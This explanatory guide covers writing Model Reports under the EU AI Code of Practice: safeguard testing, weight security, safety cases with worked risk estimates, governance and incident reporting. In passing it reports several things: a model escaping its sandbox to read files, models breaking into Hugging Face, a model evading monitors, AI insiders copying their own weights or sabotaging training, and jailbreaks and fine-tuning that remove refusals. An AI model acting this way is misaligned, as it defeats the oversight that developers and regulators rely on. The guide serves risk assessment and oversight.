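When testers break a safeguard, the provider usually trains it on the successful attack and tries the attack again. This shows only that the fix works against that attack. In the Model A example, all 20 old attempts failed after the fix, but a new team still succeeded in 0.8% of its attempts. At that rate, 200 attempts would have an 80% chance of at least one success. The provider should report both results and base its conclusions on the new team's.

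Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to SC Media, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal one. In June 2026, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all users until 1 July.

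Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers' prompts made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. This comparison supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, and the later system card lacked a check of this kind.

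Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so the government's wider testing is better evidence about other attacks. An official reading a Model Report would want to know how long the government testers worked and what access they had.

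The new filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Model Report should include such effects on users, because they put pressure on the provider to loosen the safeguard later. Anthropic has since narrowed a different filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote that filter's rules to allow more legitimate research, retrained it, and checked that it still generally triggered on dangerous content. A provider that makes such a change should also repeat the attacks, since a filter can flag every openly dangerous request in a test set and still be easier to bypass than before.

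### The Security Goal

Safety mitigations offer little protection once someone has stolen a model's parameters, also called *weights*. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND points out that a thief then needs little more than the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. It also identified at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

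The provider's description of its security mitigations starts with the *Security Goal*, which specifies the attackers the mitigations should withstand. Under Measure 6.1, the goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the provider should expect. The Code's glossary defines the outsiders as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the company.

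This definition depends on what attackers can do, so a few amateurs with a very capable hacking model could meet it. As models improve, more groups will probably reach the Code's minimum, and professional groups will exceed it. The provider must account for its models' current and expected abilities when it sets the goal.

The minimum does not expressly include governments, but the developer of a leading model should expect state hackers, and RAND considers it necessary to plan for high-priority operations by nation-states. If Model A's developer leaves governments out of its goal, it should explain why they would not want the model, or admit that it could not stop them.

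Insiders include dishonest employees, industrial spies and AI models. A model could copy its own parameters to an outside computer or sabotage the training of its successor. According to the September system card, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its *sandbox*, the closed environment it was running in, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Still, a developer whose model can break into simulated companies should test its sandboxes against that model as well as human attackers.

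### Security measures and RAND's levels

Appendix 4 has five groups of security objectives, each with specific measures:

| Group | Objectives | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders and malware out of the company's network | Multi-factor login, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Unreleased parameters | Account for every copy and prevent unauthorised copying or reading | Register of all copies, encryption, restricted access to data centres |
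| Interfaces to the parameters | Limit the people and programs that can reach them | Access checks at least every six months, code reviews, limits on outgoing data |
| Insider threats | Prevent theft and sabotage by staff or models | Background checks, sandboxes, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Confirm that the other measures work, and respond to attacks | Outside reviews, red-teaming, bug bounties, a security response team |

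The provider has to describe every measure it has taken and how the measures meet the Security Goal. One such measure is a limit on outgoing data. The parameters of leading models fill terabytes, so copying them over a slow connection takes time. If Model A's parameters take up 2 terabytes and its servers can send out at most 20 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days. The attackers that the Code requires providers to defend against, at a minimum, have several months, so this limit alone would not stop them. A limit of 5 gigabytes a day would lengthen the theft to 400 days, although thieves might be able to compress the file. Alternatively, the provider could keep the higher limit and show that its security team would notice the copying within a week.

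The provider must also state how far its measures align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers that a company could probably withstand. It covers 38 distinct ways of attacking, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 against a state that has made the company a priority target. The Code's minimum corresponds roughly to SL3.

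METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a provider can tie these levels to its risk tiers. A model reaches the framework's cyber tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The provider must have SL3 security before developing such a model, because thieves could steal the model before release. It must also verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced hacking abilities. METR offers these measures only as examples and warns that they may not be sufficient. The Code allows providers to phase in security measures as a model's abilities grow, but some measures needed against states, such as purpose-built data centres, take years to plan.

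An official needs more information than "We meet SL3", because RAND's ratings of which attackers could carry out which attacks are rough averages of expert opinion, and its lists of measures for each level are preliminary. Model A's developer should go through the SL3 measures one by one, mark those it lacks, and attach evidence that the others work. The best evidence would come from a red team that resembles the attackers in the Security Goal, which means ten professionals with several months rather than two testers who spend a week on the company's website.

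A company can also secure its model's parameters to a high level and still lose its know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that valuable research findings are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them. Appendix 4 concentrates on the parameters, so a developer that expects rivals to rebuild Model A from stolen research should address that risk separately.

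### Justifying an alternative measure

Under the Code, a provider may replace a measure in Appendix 4 with one that achieves the same objective. Acceptable reasons include the company's organisation and digital infrastructure. The provider must justify each replacement in the Model Report.

One of the measures is *confidential computing*, in which special hardware keeps data protected even while a program is using it. Its objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the parameters during use. Suppose some of Model A's chips do not support it, so the developer instead runs the model on isolated machines without remote login and requires two employees to approve any maintenance. A good justification would explain the problem with the chips and then address each attacker in the Security Goal. Outsiders would have to cross the isolated network, and a dishonest employee could not get approval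 alone. The developer could add that a red team with an administrator's password had tried for four weeks to read the parameters and failed. It should also admit that two employees working together could defeat the arrangement, and explain how it would detect them.

The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", so the developer could argue that it was not appropriate for these chips and that no justification is necessary. But an official would still need to know what protects the parameters on those machines, and would probably just ask for the explanation if the developer left it out.

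### Models that anyone can download

The security commitment ends once a provider publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, because guarding the remaining copies would be pointless. It also does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model. The Code does not specify how to compare models with different strengths. If a model were worse than a downloadable one at writing and mathematics but better at hacking, exempting it would make little sense, since a thief would still gain something new. A provider that relies on this exemption should therefore show that its model is inferior in every ability that matters for systemic risk.

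The duty to have appropriate safety mitigations has no such exemption, and it is much harder to meet for a downloadable model. Output filters, account suspensions and limits on the number of tries run on the provider's servers, so they don't protect a copy on someone else's computer. The NTIA, an American government agency, also notes that developers are less able to monitor how people use such models. Anyone with the parameters can try as many prompts as they like without being noticed, or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing.

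If Model A's developer published the chat version's parameters, the filter would no longer apply, and the joint failure rate would rise from 2% to at least 5%, the failure rate of refusal training alone. After a successful fine-tuning attack, the model would hardly refuse anything. The risk with mitigations would then be almost the same as the risk from the fully elicited model, and the developer should say so in its comparison. To claim a real difference, the developer would need a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. For example, it could remove material on hacking from the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous skills. It would then have to show that testers with the money and expertise of realistic attackers could not teach the model those skills.

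Withdrawing the model later would not solve the problem either, because the provider cannot delete other people's copies. The provider could ask hosting companies to stop offering the model, and NTIA suggests that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal requests can have some effect. But a criminal group with its own hardware could ignore such requests. The provider therefore has to consider, before publication, how attackers might use the model years later with better tools and cheaper fine-tuning.

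The Code suggests offering a model only through the provider's own servers at first. During that period, the provider can watch how people misuse the model and can still switch it off. It would learn less about fine-tuning attacks, because users can't carry them out freely until they have the parameters. Its own testers would therefore have to attempt those attacks before the provider releases the model for download.

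## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Measure 7.2 requires a provider to give "a detailed justification" for why the remaining risk is acceptable. Test results and safeguards are not enough by themselves to show that the provider may release a model.

### From a list of risks to a decision

The Code divides the work into steps, and the provider documents each one:

| Step | Measure | What the Model Report must contain |
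|---|---|---|
| Identify the systemic risks | 2.1 | How the provider searched for risks beyond the four specified ones |
| Write scenarios | 2.2 | The scenarios, as part of the results of identification |
| Model the paths to harm | 3.3 | The results, and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products |
| Estimate probability and severity | 3.4 | The estimates, with and without mitigations, and the reasons for them |
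| Compare with a tier or other criterion | 4.1 | Why the risk is acceptable, and with what safety margin |
| Decide | 4.2 | How the provider decided, and whether outsiders influenced the decision |

Every provider's list includes the four specified risks. To find others, the provider compiles candidates, considers the nature and possible sources of each, and keeps those that are systemic. Samwald and colleagues name candidates that a company might not think of, such as concentration of power, public mental health and non-human welfare. The provider must also take into account incidents and near misses with similar models. If Model A is similar to the models that broke into Hugging Face, its developer has to consider that incident even though another company's models were responsible. The report should also list the candidates that the provider rejected and explain why, so that an official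 can tell whether a missing risk was considered or overlooked.

A *risk scenario* describes one way in which the harm could come about. The provider decides how many to write and in how much detail. This gives it a lot of influence over the result, since nobody will estimate the probability of a path that is missing from the list. For cyber offence, Model A's developer might write four:

- A lone attacker with little hacking skill uses the chat version to break into a group of hospitals.
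- A professional gang uses the chat version to attack more targets at once.
- A customer with access to the version for security companies resells that access.
- Thieves steal the parameters and train the refusals away.

Scenarios for harmful manipulation are harder to write because the harm often has no clear beginning. The Signatory Taskforce, where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code, took up this problem at its third meeting. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants discussed realistic scenarios that developers could simulate in tests, involving chatbots, apps and widely distributed AI-generated content.

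In *risk modelling*, the provider breaks each scenario into the steps that must happen before the harm occurs. The lone attacker has to decide to try, get past the safeguards, avoid detection by the staff who monitor misuse, and succeed in an attack that would have failed without the model. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The Code accepts a verbal score such as "moderate", a matrix of probability and impact, or numerical ranges. People can agree on "moderate" but mean very different things, so a range such as "a 1–5% chance per year of at least €10 million in damage" gives an official more to check.

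Next, the provider compares the estimate with the criteria in its Framework. A model that reaches a risk tier can still be acceptable, but it needs stronger safeguards, and the provider has to justify why the model is safe enough with them. The provider must make this judgement for each risk and for all of them together. Suppose Model A's developer accepts up to 0.1 major incidents a year for each of the four specified risks. A model just under the limit on all four could cause almost 0.4 a year, or about one every two and a half years, and the developer has to explain whether that total is acceptable.

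The safety margin must allow for possible changes and errors in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the mitigations. For example, the model may become more capable after the tests, the testers may have missed some of its ability, or attackers may get round the safeguards. The Code also mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments. Outsiders solved nine more of the 100 hacking tasks with Model A than its developer's own staff did, so the developer would be wise to add at least nine points to its next internal score.

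The decision covers developing and using the model as well as selling it. If the risks are unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, the provider has to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, then add mitigations and repeat the assessment.

### Safety cases

Measure 7.2 does not prescribe a form for the justification, but engineers in industries such as nuclear power, aerospace and car-making have developed one, called a *safety case* (Feakins, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, follows a British defence standard in defining it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. An engineer might start with the claim that a reactor can lose its main power supply without overheating, and divide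 it into smaller claims about the back-up generators, the pumps and the staff, until a test or an expert can confirm each one. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then look for the claim that fails.

Researchers began to adapt the method to advanced AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen sorted the possible arguments by the reason a model would not cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, explained how companies and governments could use such arguments in their decisions.

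The simplest argument is *inability*, meaning that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. Goemans and colleagues sketched an inability case for cyber-attacks in 2024, and Google DeepMind's agenda treats inability as a core argument that stronger mitigations are unnecessary. If a model does badly on tasks that stand in for a real attack, it probably cannot help much with one. The argument depends on good elicitation, and it stops working as models improve. For example, OpenAI could no longer use it for cyber offence with GPT-6.2 Astra, because the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold.

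Once a model has the dangerous skill, the provider can argue that its safeguards prevent misuse. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, work through such an argument for a hypothetical developer. The developer wants to show that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk from novices above a chosen limit. Its red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each tester spends getting round the safeguards. When the system catches a tester, the developer adds a time penalty instead of banning the account. It bases the penalty on a separate test of how hard it is to return after a ban.

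An *uplift model* then converts this time into risk. Experts estimate the probability *p*(*t*) that a novice succeeds after investing time *t*, and the distribution *f*(*t*) of the time that novices are willing to invest. With *a* attempts a year and expected damage *D* for each success, the expected damage per year is:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* for a world without the model and for a world with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds. (The formula printed for the world without the model contains the wrong curve, but the definitions around it make the intention clear.)

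Safeguards reduce the risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose a novice needs 20 days to get all the useful answers from an unprotected model, and then has a 10% chance of success. If getting round the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice does not reach that 10% chance until day 60. If half of all novices would persist for 20 days but only one in twenty would persist for 60, the share of attempts that succeed falls from 5% to 0.5%.

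The uplift model has six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". For example, it assumes that the AI model affects the risk only by saving time and that attempts are independent. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that very cautious parameters could cause false alarms.

Their safety case also covers the period after release, when many more people look for jailbreaks. The red team keeps working, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation with example parameters, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. That result depends on attacks taking a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is hard to apply when an attacker needs only a few requests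 or when the harm comes quickly, as with some cyber-attacks.

The provider can also argue that the model *would not* cause the harm, even though it could. This argument matters for loss of control but does little against misuse, because the user supplies the bad intention. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), combines it with the other two arguments. The company must address every plausible path to severe harm with at least one of several claims. These include that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, that it consistently follows instructions that rule out the harm, and that people and AI systems reliably detect and stop harmful actions. The company can support the claim about instructions by testing the model at scale in realistic settings. If the model tried to escape from a closed environment, that would count against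 the claim.

Evaluation awareness weakens this kind of evidence and also affects arguments about safeguards. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues could answer that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. A provider should not simply repeat that answer now, because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. Their other answer, that a model with harmful goals of its own would probably not be interested in helping novices with this particular crime, holds up better.

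Feakins wants to rebuild safety cases about alignment on methods from safety engineering. The paper's case study covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities together with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. It draws on earlier theoretical "sketches" of safety cases. Like the hypothetical developer's case, these were not written for a real release, so a provider preparing a Model Report has few finished examples to copy.

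### Model A's argument

Model A's developer cannot argue that the model is incapable of cyber offence, because the developer's own test result is compatible with the 50% tier and the outside team's result was just above it. The developer therefore treats the tier as reached and relies on its safeguards.

Each version needs a separate argument. The argument for the security companies' version depends on vetting customers, and the argument for the helpful-only version depends on protecting it from theft. A provider can easily neglect versions with restricted access. GovAI finds that biological risk evaluations have largely focused on standard public release, and that trusted access programmes have received less consistent attention.

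For the chat version and the lone attacker, the developer might make this claim: "We expect the chat version to cause fewer than 0.1 additional major cyber-attacks a year." That is one every ten years, where "major" means at least €10 million in damage. Suppose its Framework sets this limit for a model that has reached the tier. The estimate then needs four inputs:

| Input | Best estimate | Cautious estimate | Basis |
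|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers who seriously try, per year | 20 | 40 | Police data and misuse of earlier models |
| Chance that one try gets past the safeguards | 0.8% | 2% | Attack tests after and before the latest fix |
| Chance that monitoring misses the attacker | 4% | 12% | Staff missed 2 of 50 staged attacks; 12% is the upper 95% limit |
| Chance that the model's help turns a failed attack into a major one | 3% | 10% | Panel of security experts |

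All 50 staged attacks began after the testers had got past the filter. The 4% therefore applies to people skilled enough to do that, who may also be better than average at avoiding attention.

An attacker who can open 20 accounts gets about 200 tries. At 2% per try, the chance of at least one success is 98%, so the cautious estimate is 40 × 0.98 × 0.12 × 0.10, or 0.47 major attacks a year. This is almost five times the limit, and the developer may not proceed. It introduces identity checks that should restrict each person to one account and therefore to about 10 tries, and repeats the assessment:

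| Safeguards on the chat version | Extra major attacks per year, best estimate | Extra major attacks per year, cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 4 |
| Refusal training, filter and monitoring | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Refusal training, filter, monitoring and identity checks | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| Refusal training, filter and identity checks, but no monitoring | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The Code requires a comparison with the fully elicited model, which the row without safeguards provides. The last row shows that the developer needs monitoring, because without it too many people get past the filter and refusal training, even with identity checks.

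The developer bases its decision on the cautious estimate, and its safety margin is the gap between 0.002 and 0.09. Each input adds to that gap. The 2% allows for attackers finding new techniques after the latest fix, the 12% for the small number of staged attacks, and the 10% for abilities that the testers missed or that the model gains later. Combining four pessimistic values probably gives too high a result, unless the experts were badly wrong about the fourth.

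The weakest assumption is that each attacker gets only one account. If every attacker opened a second, the cautious estimate would rise to 0.16. This assumption is difficult to test because testers cannot legally buy stolen identities. Clymer and colleagues would have experts adjust the results of a ban test to account for such illegal methods, so the weakest part of the argument depends on judgement. On these figures the developer may proceed, but by a narrow margin, and an official should ask about second accounts first.

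The developer must also list the conditions under which its argument would fail. It can derive them from the calculation:

- A jailbreak that anyone can copy stays open for a month. About 3 of the year's 40 attackers would be active in that month, and all of them could get past the filter. The cautious estimate for the year would then rise to 0.12. If the developer closed the gap within a week, the estimate would stay just below 0.1.
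- In the next 50 staged attacks, monitoring misses three or more. The upper limit would rise to about 15%, and the cautious estimate to 0.11.
- More than 45 lone attackers a year seriously try to use the model, or attackers often open second accounts.
- New tools or further training clearly raise the model's score on the main hacking test.

Conditions like these are more useful than "if new evidence emerges" because someone can check whether they have been met. The data for the third condition would come from the model's actual use. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways of using such data to complement pre-release tests.

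### Who decides and who signs

The Code does not name the person who has to sign a Model Report. A report counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the provider's own governance procedures require. Commitment 8 limits this freedom somewhat, because the provider has to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. It is presumed to have done so properly if it follows this arrangement:

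| Responsibility | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of risk management | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives in charge of the activities that create them, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who is not in charge of those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance that risk management is adequate | For example the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

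Small and medium-sized companies can use a simpler version, such as one with a single board member instead of a committee. Other providers may also depart from the arrangement, but they then lose the presumption and have to show in another way that responsibilities are clear.

In October 2026 DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, published a study of these rules, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The study concentrates on the four responsibilities because it considers them most in need of clarification. It interprets the text according to its wording, context and purpose, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers implementation priorities and a detailed checklist. The provider has to describe the allocation in its Framework, so an official can compare the planned procedure with the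 Model Report's account of the actual decision.

Measure 8.1 does not specify whose view prevails in a disagreement. Suppose Model A's head of product wants to launch, but the chief risk officer thinks the evidence on second accounts is insufficient. The officer must be independent of research and product development, but has no veto under the Code. A sensible Framework would refer such disputes to the board committee, and a candid Model Report would record the objection and any reasons the committee had for overruling it. Without such a rule, the head of product could launch anyway, and the AI Office might never learn of the objection.

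Internal auditors could check that the 50 staged attacks took place as described and that nobody removed an unfavourable result, but they would not re-estimate the risk. They should report directly to the board, since they are checking the executives' work. They also need time, staff and access to the records. Under Measure 8.2, the board has to oversee whether everyone with one of the four responsibilities has enough money, people, information and computing power.

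### Weaknesses and replies

Providers set their own risk limits, so a provider can make a risk count as acceptable by choosing a high limit. If Model A's developer had chosen a limit of 1 major attack a year instead of 0.1, the original safeguards would have met it and the developer would not have introduced identity checks. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that giving providers so much discretion, together with the industry's role in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

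Martino Lena objects that providers can make such choices without having to disclose them as decisions. These include what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing. The objection is only partly true of signatories, which have to justify their acceptance criteria in the Framework and explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed. But the Code's list of contents does not include the decision to stop testing, and a provider that stops as soon as a score falls below the tier can get a misleadingly low result. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing how to make them. Providers could already add a short list of their main choices and the alternatives they rejected.

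Some companies also have "marginal-risk" clauses in their Frameworks, which let them change their approach when a competitor releases a model that may be unsafe. The reasoning is that a model adds little risk if attackers can already use another one. But if two companies reason this way about each other, both can relax their safeguards, which leaves attackers better off than if neither had. At the July meeting, the AI Office emphasised that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

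Estimates of rare harms also rest on little data. In Model A's calculation, the developer measured the failure rates of the filter and the monitoring, but the number of attackers is partly guesswork, and a panel estimated the effect of the model's help. If the panel's cautious figure were 20% instead of 10%, the final estimate would double and exceed the limit. Experience would reveal such an error only slowly. The chance of a first year without a major attack is about 90% if the true rate is 0.1 a year, and still about 61% if it is 0.5, five times the limit.

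Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain risk model is generally more helpful than none. Without doing the calculation, Model A's developer would probably not have noticed how much the estimate depends on second accounts. The numbers are more useful for finding such weak points than for showing that the risk is 0.09 rather than 0.2. A provider should therefore report how far each input would have to change to reverse the decision.

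Providers can improve some estimates by making them together. The Code allows them to use shared forecasts for the timelines in their Frameworks. At its third meeting, the Taskforce considered combining the companies' estimates into an industry-wide view and updating it regularly. If the combined forecast for a certain level of hacking ability were ten months and Model A's developer expected it in thirty, the developer would have to explain the difference. Such forecasts need a common definition of the ability, since each company defines its own tiers. They also cover only when an ability will arrive, not how likely anyone is to use it for harm. Companies could also pool their estimates of the number of attackers. Even then, the companies' estimates could all be too high or all be too low.

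The people who write the argument usually know the planned launch date and what answer their employer wants. This invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion you already favour. When Model A's first cautious estimate came out at 0.47, the developer added a safeguard. It could instead have asked whether 40 attackers was too pessimistic and whether the panel's 10% was too high. Changing these figures to 20 attackers and 4% lowers the estimate to 0.09 without any change to the model. Each revision might sound reasonable, and someone who read only the final version would not know that the developer made them after seeing an unwelcome result.

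Several precautions would make this harder. The provider can write down its inputs and the reasons for them before it calculates the result, and report any later changes. It can ask a separate team to write the strongest case against release, and include that case and its own response in the Model Report. Outside evaluators can also write this case, with less pressure from the launch date. The Code's signs of a healthy risk culture include open challenge of decisions about risk, and incentives that discourage staff from taking excessive risks. A challenge raised two days before launch will probably change little, so the team needs to start while delaying the launch is still practical.

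Failure conditions also help, provided the developer sets them before release. After release, it will have customers and revenue to lose and will be tempted to treat each new jailbreak as minor. If it has already told the AI Office that a jailbreak that others can copy must not go unfixed for a month, it cannot easily decide in the fourth week that a month is acceptable.

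## Filing, updating and publishing the report

If Model A's developer decides that it may proceed, it has to file its report by the day of release. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also sets deadlines before and after that day. For a release on Monday 1 March 2027, they are:

| Latest date | What the developer must do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Confirm (formally approve) its Framework | Two weeks before release |
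| 22 February | Give the AI Office access to the Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 1 March | File the Model Report, or an interim version | By the time of release |
| 22 March | File the full report, if it filed an interim version | 15 business days after release |
| 1 September | File an updated report, if Model A is among its most capable models and no exception applies | Every six months |
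| 1 March 2028 | Reassess the Framework | Every 12 months |

The Framework may be due well before 15 February, because the provider must also confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model. Suppose Model A's training crossed 10^25 FLOP on 2 November 2026 and the provider notified the Commission on 16 November. The Framework would then be due by 14 December. A company that already sells such models should already have a Framework in place.

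The developer may file the report on the morning of 1 March and start selling the model that afternoon, because there is no waiting period. It may file the full report three weeks late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must then send an interim report at once, with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape. An official could read in the interim report why the developer relies on identity checks, but would have to wait for the test results. The extra time is only for writing, because the developer must finish the full risk assessment before release. The Code does not specify when the Office decides about good faith, so a developer that wants the extension should ask well before 1 March.

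The developer can skip the September update if Model A's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. Models that count as similarly safe or safer for every risk are also exempt. Suppose the developer skips the update because it plans to release Model B on 20 September, then postpones the release until December. The Code does not address this case, but the developer should file the update promptly because the reason for skipping it no longer applies.

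### When an earlier update is due

Six months is a long time for a model that people are trying to misuse. Measure 7.6 therefore requires an earlier update if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the failure conditions in the provider's own report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
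- People use the model differently, or companies have built it into new kinds of products.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, or testers now have much better methods.

A model can therefore need a new report even if it hasn't changed, for example after a new benchmark like the one that tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's control over its written reasoning.

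When a provider changes its model, it has to finish the new assessment and update the report before customers get the change. It can delay a planned change until then, whereas outsiders may discover a jailbreak at any time. Suppose the developer wants to let the chat version run software that scans networks. In its earlier tests, hacking tools raised the helpful-only version's score from 31 tasks to 42, so the new software could make the chat version much better at hacking. If the developer released the change before assessing it, attackers could use the stronger version for weeks before anyone had estimated the risk.

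This rule applies only to changes that materially undermine the justification, so small changes can add up without triggering it, as they can with successive reference models. Model A's cautious estimate is 0.09 major attacks a year, and the limit is 0.1. Three changes that each raise the estimate by 5% would take it over the limit. To catch this, the developer should compare each new version with the one in its last filed report, not with the version it replaces.

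Every update needs a changelog with a version number, the date, and an explanation of what changed and why. The provider must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. If Model A's board committee approves an update on Thursday 10 June 2027, the deadline is 17 June. But the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, so it could spend two months drafting and still meet the five-day deadline. An official could spot such a delay more easily if the changelog also recorded when the provider first learned of the problem.

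### Monitoring after release

A provider will miss most reasons to update its Model Report unless it looks for them. Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the model after release, partly to find out whether the report needs updating. Suggested methods include bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, searching known malware and public forums for signs of the model's use, and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect users' privacy.

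According to CADE, the AI Office explained at the signatories' meeting on 17 July 2026 that data on how people use a model can also inform risk assessments. Model A's developer can use such data to check its estimate of the number of lone attackers. Its cautious figure was 40 a year, and more than 45 was one of its failure conditions. If its staff record 14 serious attempts in the first three months, that is a rate of 56 a year. At that rate, the cautious estimate rises from 0.09 to 0.12, which is over the limit. This could be chance, since a true rate of 45 a year would produce at least 14 attempts in three months about 24% of the time. But the developer needs only reasonable grounds, not proof, and its staff probably missed some attackers, so it should start the reassessment without waiting for a full year of data.

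Misbehaviour by the model itself is harder to monitor because it is rare. Suppose a million runs include ten in which the model attacks a system it has no permission to access. A monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs would raise about 1,010 alarms, 99% of them false. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, raises this problem for any oversight that relies on reading models' reasoning. In that incident, OpenAI's staff found the first usable signs in technical data about the company's infrastructure, not in records of what the models had written.

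Outside evaluators with access to the released model may notice what the provider's own staff miss. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately collecting users' confidential data and not using their findings to make threats. A provider may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. An evaluator who tells Model A's developer about a flaw on 1 June 2027 can therefore normally publish it by 13 July.

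### Reporting serious incidents

Serious incidents need a separate and much faster report. The Code turns Article 55's "without undue delay" into deadlines that start when the provider learns of its model's involvement:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
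| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. A provider has less time to report a breach than a death because a breach can still be spreading while the provider investigates.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the planned response. The provider may leave gaps if it marks them. The law firm act legal's guide, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, describes the duty as one "to report what is known, not to know the unknowable immediately". Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

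Suppose that on 7 June 2027, Model A's developer learns that criminals used the chat version to break into a group of hospitals. The initial report is due by 12 June, or by 9 June if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospitals' work. The developer must then send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If it is resolved on 1 August, the final report is due by 30 September and must include an analysis of the root cause.

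The developer also has to reconsider its Model Report, because the incident report does not address whether the risk is still acceptable. If the attack did at least €10 million in damage, it counts as a major attack in the developer's calculation. If the true rate were 0.1 major attacks a year, the chance of one in the first 14 weeks would be under 3%, so the original estimate was probably too low. The root cause analysis can show which input was wrong. If the criminals had used 30 accounts, for example, the developer would know that its identity checks had failed, and it would have to recalculate the risk without relying on them.

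It is often unclear whether an incident is serious enough to report. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines serious incidents by their harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches are not on that list, although the Code sets a deadline for reporting them. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined.

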